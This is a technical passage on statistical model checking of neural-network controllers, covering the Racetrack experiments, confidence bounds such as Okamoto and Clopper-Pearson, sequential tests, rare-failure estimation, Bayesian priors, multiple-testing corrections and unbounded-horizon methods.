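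In PyDSMC, a tool by Gros and colleagues, the user can write a monitor as a short function that reads the whole run. In one example, from Minigrid, an agent crosses a grid while three obstacles move at random. The monitor reports a collision if the last reward was −1, because nothing else in this task earns a negative reward. This is concise, but if somebody later changed the penalty to −2, the monitor would stop reporting collisions and the controller would appear perfectly safe.

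Some tools generate the monitor from a formula instead. *RLRom*, by Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang, connects common reinforcement-learning software to signal temporal logic, a relative of the temporal logic in the first section that is suited to measured quantities and timing. A formula in this logic can express that whenever the deviation exceeds 5, it falls below 2 again within 20 steps. Writing the formula still takes care. Whichever method the analyst uses, it is worth trying the monitor on a few handmade runs with obvious verdicts, including one that crashes on the last permitted step.

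### Standing still, stalls and timeouts

A version of the lane-keeping controller that stops the vehicle permanently as soon as the deviation reaches 5 would never crash, so it would satisfy "never crashes" with probability 1. The original satisfies the same requirement over 1,000 steps with probability 0.9996. If the requirement is instead to reach a goal 1,000 steps down the road, the original still succeeds in 99.96 per cent of runs, but the cautious version succeeds in only about 64 per cent because it stops early in the rest. Which controller scores higher therefore depends on the requirement being tested.

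Learned controllers can avoid crashing without reaching the goal. The agent that Gros and colleagues tested on Minigrid had an estimated collision probability of 0, but it reached the goal in only 49 per cent of runs. They concluded from the average run length of 112 steps that it often stood still until the step limit. During training for the Racetrack experiments, networks learned to stay where they were or drive in circles when the penalty for a crash was too high, and to crash quickly when it was too low.

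A run can therefore end in at least four ways, and different requirements count them differently:

| How the run ends | Never crashes | Reaches the goal without crashing |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle reaches the goal | yes | yes |
| The vehicle crashes | no | no |
| The vehicle is still moving or standing at the step limit | yes, up to the limit | no |
| The controller stalls because it gives an impossible command | yes | no |

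It is a good idea to report all four frequencies. In another test by Gros and colleagues, on an extension of Racetrack with a limit of 100 steps, the controller reached the goal in 84 per cent of runs and crashed in 8 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent presumably ran out of time. If only the crash rate were reported, readers might assume that the other 92 per cent of runs reached the goal.

Most reinforcement-learning simulators follow an interface called Gymnasium, which distinguishes these cases by setting one of two flags at the end of a run. *Terminated* means that the task itself has ended, for example in a crash or at the goal, while *truncated* means that something outside the task, usually a step limit, has cut the run short. A monitor that treats both as "finished" will classify timeouts according to its last rule.

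The step limit should come from the requirement if possible. For example, if a delivery has to arrive within ten minutes, a run that takes longer is a failure. If the requirement has no limit, the simulation still needs one, and a run that reaches it is still undecided. Over long horizons, these undecided runs can distort the estimate. Leaving out the limit is risky even if every run eventually ends, because runs can take very long. Gros and colleagues tested a controller for the video game Breakout without a step limit. The controller lost its first life after about 260 steps on average, but a whole run lasted about 26,000 steps. Simulating 10,000 runs took more than ten hours, while none of their other tests took more than an hour.

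### Deep statistical model checking

In 2020, Timo Gros, Holger Hermanns, Jörg Hoffmann, Michaela Klauck and Marcel Steinmetz combined these steps into *deep statistical model checking*. The network makes the choices that a Markov decision process leaves open. It serves as an *oracle*, meaning that the checker only queries it.

The result is almost a Markov chain, but there is one gap. Some actions may be unavailable in some states, and a network may choose one of them anyway. Training the network so that this can never happen leads to a difficult optimisation problem. The checker could instead take the network's next-best action that is available. The team decided against this because choosing an unavailable action is a defect, and they wanted the test to reveal it. They added an extra state to the model, written ‡, with no way out. If A(s) is the set of actions available in state s, the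 transition probabilities become

- T(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′), if π(s) is in A(s);
- T(s, ‡) = 1, if π(s) is not in A(s);
- T(‡, ‡) = 1.

Every run now continues whatever the network does, and the model is a proper Markov chain. A run that enters ‡ has stalled and will never reach the goal or crash, as in the last row of the table above. An analyst can also estimate the probability of a stall directly, as the probability of "eventually ‡".

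The team implemented the method in modes, an existing statistical model checker. Because modes and the usual training software are written in different programming languages, the team exported the network's weights to a file, and modes rebuilt the network from it. This is simple because running a network is much easier than training one. Each call to the network took 1 to 4 milliseconds. The test applies to the rebuilt copy, so an analyst who does the same should check that it gives the same outputs as the original.

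The method also assumes that the network's inputs can be obtained from the model's state. For a network that steers by camera, the model would have to produce an image for every state, which the team left for future work.

Mazouni and colleagues point out that the original implementation expects a formal model in JANI, a format for exchanging models between tools. Most reinforcement learning tasks exist only as simulation code, so PyDSMC instead works with any simulator that follows the Gymnasium interface. Without a formal model, however, an exact model checker cannot compute how well the best possible controller would do. Open choices are also harder to spot, because the programmer has already resolved them somewhere in the code, perhaps arbitrarily.

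### The Racetrack experiments

The team tested the method on Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. The vehicle has a position on the grid and a velocity, both pairs of whole numbers. At each step the controller can change each component of the velocity by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine actions, and the vehicle then moves by the new velocity. The road is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the action fails and the velocity stays the same. The vehicle crashes if it hits a wall or leaves the grid.

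The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and took 15 numbers as input: the position, the velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions and three measures of the distance to the goal. They learned from a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of between 20 and 50 for a crash, with later rewards counting for less. The team then checked requirements that differed from this reward, estimating the probability of "eventually crashed" and that of "not crashed until at the goal" separately for every starting cell on the track, at velocity 0. They allowed an error of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence and cut off runs at 10,000 steps.

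This confidence level applies to each cell separately. On a track with 400 cells, up to 20 estimates could be expected to be off by more than 0.01. That matters little for the overall results, but an analyst shouldn't conclude much from a single cell that looks slightly worse than its neighbours.

The results are maps in which the colour of each cell shows the probability of a crash when starting there. On the smallest of three tracks, this probability was mostly below 0.1, though it was higher in the left turn just before the goal. On the other two, Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 over large parts of the track. The networks tested were those with the highest rewards in training. The risk generally grew with distance from the goal, as expected if each additional turn is another opportunity to crash.

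The team then made the road more slippery, so that actions failed with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, and tested a network on Barto-big without retraining it. The model was small enough for them to also compute the highest probability of reaching the goal that any controller could achieve, which was below 1 on such a road. The network came close to this optimum only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere. The team needed the exact comparison to tell how much of the loss was due to the road and how much to the network.

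Another experiment on Barto-big compared the controller after 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes. The average reward rose slightly between the two, to its highest value, and the probability of reaching the goal improved over most of the track. In one area near the start, however, that probability fell below 0.25. A developer who relied on the training curve would have chosen the later version without noticing the drop.

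On Ring, the difference between the two networks came from their starting states in training. One started every training episode on the starting line, and the other started at random places. The first happened to reach the goal along the bottom of the ring and kept to that route, so it has no useful training for the top. This does no harm as long as the vehicle always starts on the line and stays on course.

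Developers can use maps like these to see where more training would help. The project's website, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, describes a later technique that automates this. It pauses training at regular intervals, estimates the probabilities in different regions, and concentrates further training on the weak regions. According to the website, this significantly improved the controllers' behaviour in critical situations. Because these estimates influence the controller's training, the final test again needs fresh runs.

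The team also measured the effort each check took, which followed an easy-hard-easy pattern over the course of training. Barely trained networks nearly always crashed and well-trained ones nearly always reached the goal, so a few runs were enough for a clear result. Networks in between had mixed results and needed the most runs. Effort also varied along a single track. Near the start, a poor network failed so regularly that it was quicker to check than a good one, but in the first bend its results varied and checking it took much longer. A simple hand-written controller, which braked near walls and accelerated otherwise, needed more runs than the neural networks because its results also varied.

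To test the method on larger models, the team enlarged Barto-big by dividing each cell into up to 25 smaller ones. The largest version had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly increased, and the computing time per starting cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map, because the vehicle had further to go. A complete map still takes a lot of computing time, since a larger track also has more starting cells. The whole study took 158,377 hours of processing time. But the runs are independent, so an analyst can spread them across many computers or test only a sample of the starting cells.

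## Choosing the number of runs and the confidence bound

The Racetrack team allowed an error of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence for each starting cell. An analyst can calculate the number of runs from the chosen error and confidence level, but the result depends on the formula, and several popular formulas give less than the stated confidence.

The true probability of a crash is p, the number of runs is k, and the fraction of runs that crash is p̂. The allowed error is ε, and δ is the allowed chance of a larger error, so 95 per cent confidence means δ = 0.05. A procedure's *coverage* is the proportion of its intervals that would contain p if the whole procedure were repeated many times. A procedure is *sound* if its coverage is at least 1 − δ for every value of p. An average coverage of at least 1 − δ over all values of p isn't enough, because the controller under test has only one value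 of p and the analyst doesn't know it.

### The Okamoto bound

In 1959 Okamoto proved that

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2kε²).

The same limit holds for underestimates, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2kε²). Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for k gives

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 40, about 3.69, and the denominator is 0.0002, which gives 18,445 runs. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases the count only to 26,492. Reducing the error to 0.001, with δ still at 0.05, takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million.

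Hoeffding later extended the bound to averages of any quantity with known limits, so it often goes by his name. Analysts of learned controllers still use it. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to propose control sequences. A filter replaces any sequence that fails its checks with a safe backup. In tests on four systems, the filter let through between 97.2 and 99.1 per cent of the proposals. The fraction let through in each test run lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's version bounds the average fraction.

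When each run either crashes or doesn't, the bound requires more runs than necessary. It has to hold with the same ε for every crash probability p, although the fraction of crashes varies much less from sample to sample when p is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, uses the exact distribution of the number of crashes. Suppose c of the k runs crash. The upper limit is the value of p at which c or fewer crashes would have probability δ/2. The lower limit is the value at which c or more crashes would have probability δ/2. Any p outside these limits would make the observed count surprising. As a formula, the interval is

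[B(δ/2; c, k − c + 1), B(1 − δ/2; c + 1, k − c)],

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, a function that most statistical software provides. The lower limit is 0 if no run crashes, and the upper limit is 1 if all of them do.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when half the runs crash, so Budde and colleagues set the number of runs, k, in advance to the smallest value for which even the widest interval stays within ±ε. For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, this gives 9,701 runs, little more than half the 18,445 that the Okamoto bound requires for the same guarantee. They recommend Clopper-Pearson for estimating probabilities and advise against the Okamoto bound. Two other methods give shorter intervals in some cases, but they are harder to program and much slower to compute.

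The saving is larger when crashes are rare. Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle crashes in 43 of 10,000 runs, each 10,000 steps long, and the true crash probability is 0.0043. The Clopper-Pearson interval goes from 0.0031 to 0.0058, while the Okamoto interval for the same runs goes from 0 to 0.018.

An analyst can also work in two stages, first using part of the allowed error probability to get a rough interval for p, then calculating how many further runs are enough for any p in that interval. If the 43 crashes came from a first stage with 99 per cent confidence, p would be below about 0.0063. Estimating p to within 0.001 would then take fewer than 30,000 further runs, compared with about 960,000 if the analyst had to allow for p = 0.5.

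### Deciding between yes and no

To check a requirement such as "the vehicle crashes within 10,000 steps with probability at most 0.01", we only need to decide whether the probability is within that limit. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, which Younes and Simmons used in their founding procedure for statistical model checking, often needs far fewer runs to do this than estimating the probability would.

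No test can be reliable when p is almost exactly at the threshold, because p = 0.0099 and p = 0.0101 produce practically the same data. The analyst therefore chooses an *indifference region* around the threshold, in which either verdict is acceptable. Let it run from p₀ = 0.008 to p₁ = 0.012. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) writes out the quantity that the test follows. It is the probability of the observed sequence of verdicts if p were at the upper edge of the region, divided by its probability if p were at the lower edge. With m crashes in n runs, this ratio is

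p₁ᵐ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᵐ / [p₀ᵐ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵐ].

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a running total, and the test becomes simple bookkeeping:

1. Choose α, the allowed chance of rejecting a controller with p at most p₀, and β, the allowed chance of accepting one with p at least p₁. Here both are 0.05.
2. Start the total at 0.
3. After a crash, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is 0.405. After a safe run, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is −0.00404.
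4. If the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), which is 2.94, stop and reject the controller. If it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), which is −2.94, stop and accept it. Otherwise make another run.

Without any crashes, the test accepts after 729 runs, and each crash adds about 100. The lane-keeping vehicle crashes in about one run in 234, so the test accepts it after about 1,300 runs on average. A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need about 6,600. The advantage shrinks when p is close to the threshold. At p = 0.01 the total barely drifts in either direction, so the test takes more than 5,000 runs on average, and sometimes many more.

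Budde and colleagues consider the test sound if the user treats the indifference region as the allowed error. The boundaries in step 4, which *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) also gives, are slightly too close together to guarantee that both errors stay below 0.05. They only limit each error to α/(1 − β) or β/(1 − α), about 0.053 here. Moving them out to ±ln 20, or ±3.00, provides that guarantee.

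### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory statistics courses teach a simpler interval,

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k),

which treats the error of p̂ as normally distributed. This is accurate enough when both crashes and safe runs are plentiful. But suppose an analyst makes 100 runs of the lane-keeping vehicle at 10,000 steps. With probability 0.65 none of them crashes. Then p̂ is 0, the square root is 0, and the "95 per cent interval" is the single number 0, which is wrong. The true coverage is 35 per cent. With 1,000 runs it rises to 92 per cent, which is still below the promised 95. For 100 runs without a crash, Clopper-Pearson gives an interval from 0 to 0.036.

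Improved versions of the normal interval, such as the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, come closer to the nominal coverage, but they still guarantee it only on average over p. Budde and colleagues therefore classify them as unsound too.

The second common mistake is to recalculate the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the same random outcomes as the estimate. If the runs so far happen to include unusually few crashes, the interval is narrow, so sampling stops while the estimate is too low and before later runs can correct it.

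Even the Clopper-Pearson interval loses its guaranteed coverage if sampling stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. For the lane-keeping vehicle at a horizon of 49,000 steps, the crash probability is 0.0208. If sampling stops once the 95 per cent interval is within ±0.01, it can stop after 183 runs with no crashes, 276 runs with one or 347 runs with two. The upper limit is below the true probability in all three cases (it is 0.02 in the first). These outcomes have probabilities of 2.1, 1.2 and 1.0 per cent, so the interval is too low 4.3 per cent of the time, although this should happen at most 2.5 per cent of the time.

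Budde and colleagues measured how much the two mistakes matter on 44 benchmark problems. They estimated average costs rather than probabilities, but used the same kind of procedures. They repeated each analysis 5,000 times at 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 runs per analysis, the normal interval's coverage was clearly below 95 per cent on 10 problems, and as low as 90.8 per cent. When they instead stopped as soon as the normal interval was narrow enough, coverage fell short on 16 problems, and was as low as 72.3 per cent.

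### What the tools do by default

The same team reviewed the default settings of the statistical model checkers they knew of. Eight tools could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and five of these used a provably sound method. C-SMC, Plasma Lab and the previous version of modes used the Okamoto bound, while Cosmos and Uppaal SMC used Clopper-Pearson. PRISM used an interval based on Student's t distribution, which is related to the normal interval and has the same weakness.

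When the user specified a precision, only two of the ten tools, Plasma Lab and SBIP, had a sound default. Both used the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. Most of the others stopped once a confidence interval was narrow enough. SMC Storm and the previous version of modes used a method by Chen that had adequate coverage in the team's calculations but lacks a complete proof. The team has since changed modes to choose the number of runs from the Clopper-Pearson worst case.

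Users of the other tools can avoid most of the problem by fixing the number of runs in advance, reading off the number of crashes and calculating the Clopper-Pearson interval themselves. This doesn't work if the tool decides when to stop.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Analysts sometimes need to check results as they come in. Each trial with a physical robot takes a person's time, and it would be wasteful to finish 60 trials if the first 20 settled the question. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually compare two robot controllers on 10 to 60 trials each. Adding a few more trials when the result is unclear and running the test again makes a false positive more likely.

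A *confidence sequence* lets the analyst check the results after every run by computing a new interval each time. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) defines it by the condition that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary interval gives this guarantee only for a single check at a time chosen in advance.

A simple construction, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses for experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, spreads δ over all future looks. The n-th look gets the share

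δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

and these shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Putting δₙ into the Okamoto bound gives an interval of p̂ ± √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)). Valid intervals after every single run turn out to be expensive, while a few planned looks are affordable:

| Procedure | Runs for an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, one look | at most 9,701 |
| Okamoto, one look | 18,445 |
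| Okamoto, ten planned looks with a tenth of δ each | 29,958 |
| Okamoto, a look after every run | about 139,000 |

Newer methods waste much less. One of them uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the crash probability p is at least m. Each run multiplies the gambler's fortune by 1 + λ(m − Y), where Y is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. The gambler may change λ from run to run, using only earlier results. If the claim is true, the fortune does not grow on average, and a theorem Ville proved in 1939 shows that it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. An analyst can therefore reject the claim with 95 per cent confidence as soon as the fortune reaches 20, regardless of how they chose when to check. Running this test for every m at once and discarding each m for which the fortune has reached 20 gives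 an upper limit for p.

With m = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, a safe run of the lane-keeping vehicle multiplies the fortune by 1.005 and a crash roughly halves it. At the 10,000-step horizon, the fortune typically reaches 20 after about 1,500 runs. This is slightly more than Wald's test needed, but it doesn't require choosing an indifference region. With the maximum bet, λ = 1/(1 − m), the fortune would reach 20 after 299 safe runs in a row, but the first crash would reduce it to zero.

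Current robotics papers use several methods of this kind. To compare two controllers, Snyder and colleagues set a maximum number of trials in advance and compute how lopsided the results must be at each stage for the comparison to stop. Their test needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods, but it is inconclusive if the controllers are too close to separate within the maximum. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores that give partial credit, for example to a robot that picks up a cup but fails to put it on the shelf. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, use simulators to help with the bets, but the certificate concerns the robot's average real-world performance.

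### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 sounds small, but it is useless when the true probability is 0.0043. An estimate of 0.0043 ± 0.01 fits a controller that never crashes as well as one that crashes three times as often as this one. For rare failures it makes more sense to limit the error relative to p. The standard error of p̂, its typical deviation from p, is √(p(1 − p)/k), and dividing by p gives the relative standard error

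√((1 − p)/(pk)).

A relative standard error of 10 per cent requires k = 100(1 − p)/p runs, where p is the probability being estimated. This is about 23,000 runs for the lane-keeping vehicle at 10,000 steps. The 95 per cent interval still extends about a fifth of the estimate in each direction.

These runs contain about 230 million steps. At 1 to 4 milliseconds per network call, as in the Racetrack experiments, one processor would need between three and eleven days. Shortening the horizon to 1,000 steps wouldn't reduce this time, because each run would be about ten times less likely to crash and the analyst would need ten times as many runs, each a tenth as long. At either horizon, the sample has to contain about 100 crashes, and the vehicle crashes once in 2.3 million steps.

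For a failure with a probability of one in a million, the same precision takes 100 million runs with *plain sampling*, which draws runs from the model's own distribution. Importance sampling and importance splitting can reduce the number of runs by making failures more frequent in the sample and correcting for this afterwards.

### When no run fails

The test of a good controller often ends without a single failure. If the true probability is p, n runs in a row are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the p for which this equals 0.05, because any larger p would have made such a clean record even less likely. Solving for p gives

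p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since ln 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is a one-sided bound, so all of the allowed 5 per cent is on one side.

After 700 safe runs, the bound is 3/700, or 0.0043. The lane-keeping vehicle's true crash probability at 10,000 steps is also 0.0043, so about 5 per cent of samples of 700 runs contain no crash. Concluding from such a sample that the vehicle never crashes would be badly wrong, but the bound would still be about right. Showing that a probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million safe runs.

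One failure during those 3 million runs raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. An analyst who then continues to 4.7 million is again looking at the results twice. If the true failure probability is exactly one in a million, this plan wrongly approves the controller with probability 0.076 instead of 0.05. The analyst should either judge the controller by the original plan alone or use a method that allows for repeated looks.

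### Ultra-reliable software and test miles

Engineers faced this problem long before learned controllers existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

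Butler and Finelli also considered testing faster than real time, which would help with slow systems. A program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. Flight control handles ten or more inputs a second, and they saw no way to speed that up enough. Simulation has since made this somewhat more feasible. At 1 millisecond per network call, a controller that acts ten times a second runs 100 times faster than real time, so 10,000 processors would take about 14 months to reach one expected failure. The simulator would also have to reproduce, at the right frequency, events that happen once in a million years, which is probably harder.

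Another idea is to fix each failure as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use data from a command and control system to show why the improvement slows. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7, while the total testing time rose by a factor of 12. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so each later fix removes a rarer one. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a network after a failure is a fix of this kind, and it changes all of the controller's behaviour, so the earlier safe runs are weak evidence about the new version.

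Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone cannot show that autonomous vehicles are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries, because it would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They calculated, as reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same number. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Estimating such a rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

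All these calculations treat the system as a black box. They show that failure-free operation alone cannot support a claim of extreme reliability in a practical amount of time. The system may still be that reliable, and other kinds of evidence might help support the claim.

### What prior belief adds

A Bayesian analyst can include other evidence. They start with a *prior*, a distribution expressing their beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it gives a probability for what people want to know, such as whether the system will survive its next 1,000 hours.

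They assume a constant but unknown failure rate and describe the prior belief about it by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Roughly, this prior is worth as much as having already seen a failures in b hours. After t₀ further hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer with no prior knowledge, they arrive at a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). Setting t = t₀ gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting 10⁹ hours would require 10⁹ hours of testing.

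We can check the formula against the lane-keeping vehicle, which crashes about once in 65 hours of driving. If it survives its first 65 hours, the observer without prior knowledge gives it a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 65. The true chance is 37 per cent, so the formula slightly overestimates it here.

Suppose two observers both watch a system run for 1,000 hours without failure. One starts with no prior knowledge and ends with a median time to failure of 1,000 hours. The other starts with a = 1 and b = 1,000,000 and ends with a median of 1,001,000 hours. The second observer's confidence comes almost entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini draw the same conclusion from a similar example. The reply therefore moves the difficulty to the prior, because someone who claims extreme reliability after a short test must be able to justify having believed in it beforehand.

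They looked for such justifications and found little. A good record with earlier products counts only if the new product is similar, and nobody had a convincing way to measure similarity for software. Even in the ideal case, after n successes in n projects, an observer who started with no knowledge should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 0.92 after ten successes. The argument is at least as strong for neural networks because two networks with the same architecture and training method can behave very differently, as the two on the Ring track did.

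Experts are often only partly confident in a bound, for example 99 per cent confident that the probability of failure per run is below one in a million. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what such a belief can support. In the worst case, there is a 1 per cent chance that the system fails on every run. The expected probability of failure is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01, or about one in a hundred. A short test is valuable here because a handful of safe runs nearly rules out a system that always fails, though it is much weaker evidence against one that fails once in 10,000 runs.

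Some model checkers also offer Bayesian tests. *SReach* (2014), a tool for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, can use Wald's test or a *Bayes factor*, which measures how strongly the runs favour one hypothesis over the other. The Bayes factor also depends on a prior whenever a hypothesis covers a range of probabilities. Reasonable priors give nearly the same answer when there are thousands of runs and some failures. With few or no failures, an analyst should report the prior alongside the result and show how the result changes under a more sceptical prior.

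According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at the standard's strictest level, but also recognises that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Testing many controllers and reporting the best

Every calculation so far concerns one controller, one start and one requirement. Suppose a developer tests 20 saved versions of the lane-keeping network on 1,000 runs each, at 10,000 steps, and all of them have the same true crash probability of 0.0043. Each version would typically crash about four times. But with probability 0.78, at least one version crashes no more than once, and with probability 0.24, at least one doesn't crash at all. If the developer reports only the best version, the reported crash rate will probably be less than a quarter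 of the true rate.

Retesting the chosen version on fresh runs removes this bias without any correction. Without the budget for a retest, the error probability has to cover all the candidates. With the Bonferroni correction from the previous section, each of 20 versions gets δ = 0.0025 instead of 0.05. The Okamoto count rises from 18,445 to about 33,400 runs per version, and the bound for a version without failures becomes 6/n instead of 3/n. For the 400 starting cells of a Racetrack map, the count would be 48,402 per cell. These increases are modest because the number of runs per candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With the correction, the analyst can pick out the best or worst cell after seeing the results and still trust its interval.

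*Holm's procedure* is stricter than no correction but less strict than Bonferroni's. It tests yes-or-no claims using their *p-values*. A claim's p-value is the highest probability of results at least this favourable if the claim were false. Suppose we test whether each of four controllers has a crash probability below 0.01, and get p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.04. Bonferroni's correction compares each p-value with 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and approves only the first controller. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first that is too large. In this example, it approves all four controllers. Both methods keep the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of even one false approval, at or below 5 per cent.

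Ranking controllers takes many more comparisons, since 10 controllers form 45 pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) divides the allowed error among the pairs, and whenever one pair is decided, its share passes to the others. Holm's procedure is the special case in which all pairs start with equal shares. The tests are valid at any stopping time, so the method can also choose which controller to run next. Simulator results may guide the initial division. If researchers fix the division before the first real trial, the error limit holds even when the simulator is misleading, though the ranking takes longer. On robot benchmarks, the method needed up to 50 per cent fewer trials on real robots than existing methods with comparable guarantees.

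The same problem arises when a controller is updated many times, because a developer who keeps retraining and retesting it will eventually get a favourable result by luck. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) gives each test its own error level and requires that the candidate is fixed before its test and has never trained on the test runs. One possible schedule gives the first test half of the allowed 5 per cent, the second a quarter and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent however many tests follow. Later tests then need more safe runs to reach the same bound. In the tenth, the bound after n safe runs would be about 10/n instead of 3/n.

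These corrections work only if the analyst counts everything the team tried, including unreported versions and requirements reworded after a disappointing result. A report should therefore state how many controllers, starting states and requirements the team tested, and which of them it chose before seeing any runs.

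## Handling long and unlimited horizons

The intervals and tests in the previous section assume that every run ends with a verdict. A step limit guarantees this, so an analyst can check a step-limited requirement on a black-box system. Without a limit, a run that hasn't crashed stays undecided however long it is.

Suppose a kerb stops a second lane-keeping vehicle from getting past deviation 9, so that it stays at 9 whenever the original would have crashed. The two vehicles behave identically until then, and in more than 99 per cent of 10,000-step runs the original does not crash. Over an unlimited horizon, however, the original is certain to crash, because from any deviation it has at least a 0.2¹⁰ chance of crashing within the next ten steps. The vehicle with the kerb never crashes. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a coin in *Confidence Sequences for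 Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. If heads is possible, it will eventually come up with probability 1, but no finite number of tails can show that it is impossible. Any guarantee for an unlimited horizon therefore requires some knowledge of the system.

### What a method has to know

In a chain with finitely many states, every run eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave, and then keeps revisiting every state in it. Such a set is called a *bottom strongly connected component*, and *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that these sets determine everything about a chain's behaviour in the limit. The only such set is the crash for the original vehicle, and the deviations 0 to 9 for the vehicle with the kerb. Once a run has visited every state in the set, it cannot reach any new ones, so the analyst can stop.

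It is hard to tell when a run has reached that point. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) sorts the known methods by the information they need. Here p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the model.

| The analyst must know | What the method does with it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Which states can follow which | Finds the states that can never lead to the goal, and stops runs there | The search can be as hard as exact computation |
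| The number of states and p_min | Calculates a sufficient run length in advance | The length grows exponentially with the number of states |
| The second-largest eigenvalue λ | Stops runs at random, rarely enough for the estimate to converge | Finding λ is as hard as the original problem |
| p_min alone | Watches each run until it seems caught | Slow when inescapable sets are large |

In 2010, Younes, Clarke and Zuliani proposed a method that stops each run with a small fixed probability after every step and gives late successes extra weight to make up for the runs it cut off. The stopping probability must be no more than 1 − λ, where the eigenvalue λ measures how slowly the chain settles and a value near 1 means very slowly. For the lane-keeping vehicle, 1 − λ is the failure rate per step, about one in 2.3 million, so an analyst who knew it would not need the test. Guessing the stopping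 probability can give a wrong answer, as it did when Daca and colleagues tried 0.001 on a chain of only 41 states in which runs take about two million steps to settle.

Other methods use the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters. According to Kueffner and colleagues, the mixing time is also as hard to compute as the probability itself.

### Watching a run until it seems caught

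The algorithm of Daca, Henzinger, Křetínský and Petrov needs only p_min, or any positive number known to be no larger. For the requirement "eventually reaches the goal", it handles each run as follows:

1. Simulate the run and record its states and transitions. If it reaches the goal, answer yes and stop.
2. Look for a *candidate*, a set of states among which the run keeps moving and which no recorded transition leaves.
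3. Count the visits to each state since the set became a candidate. If the run leaves the set or enlarges it, start again with the next candidate.
4. When every state in the candidate has k visits, answer no and stop.

Suppose the candidate has an exit after all. The exit leads out of one particular state and has a probability of at least p_min. The run has left that state at least k times without taking the exit, and the chance of this is at most

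(1 − p_min)ᵏ.

The analyst doesn't know which state might have the exit, so every state in the set needs k visits.

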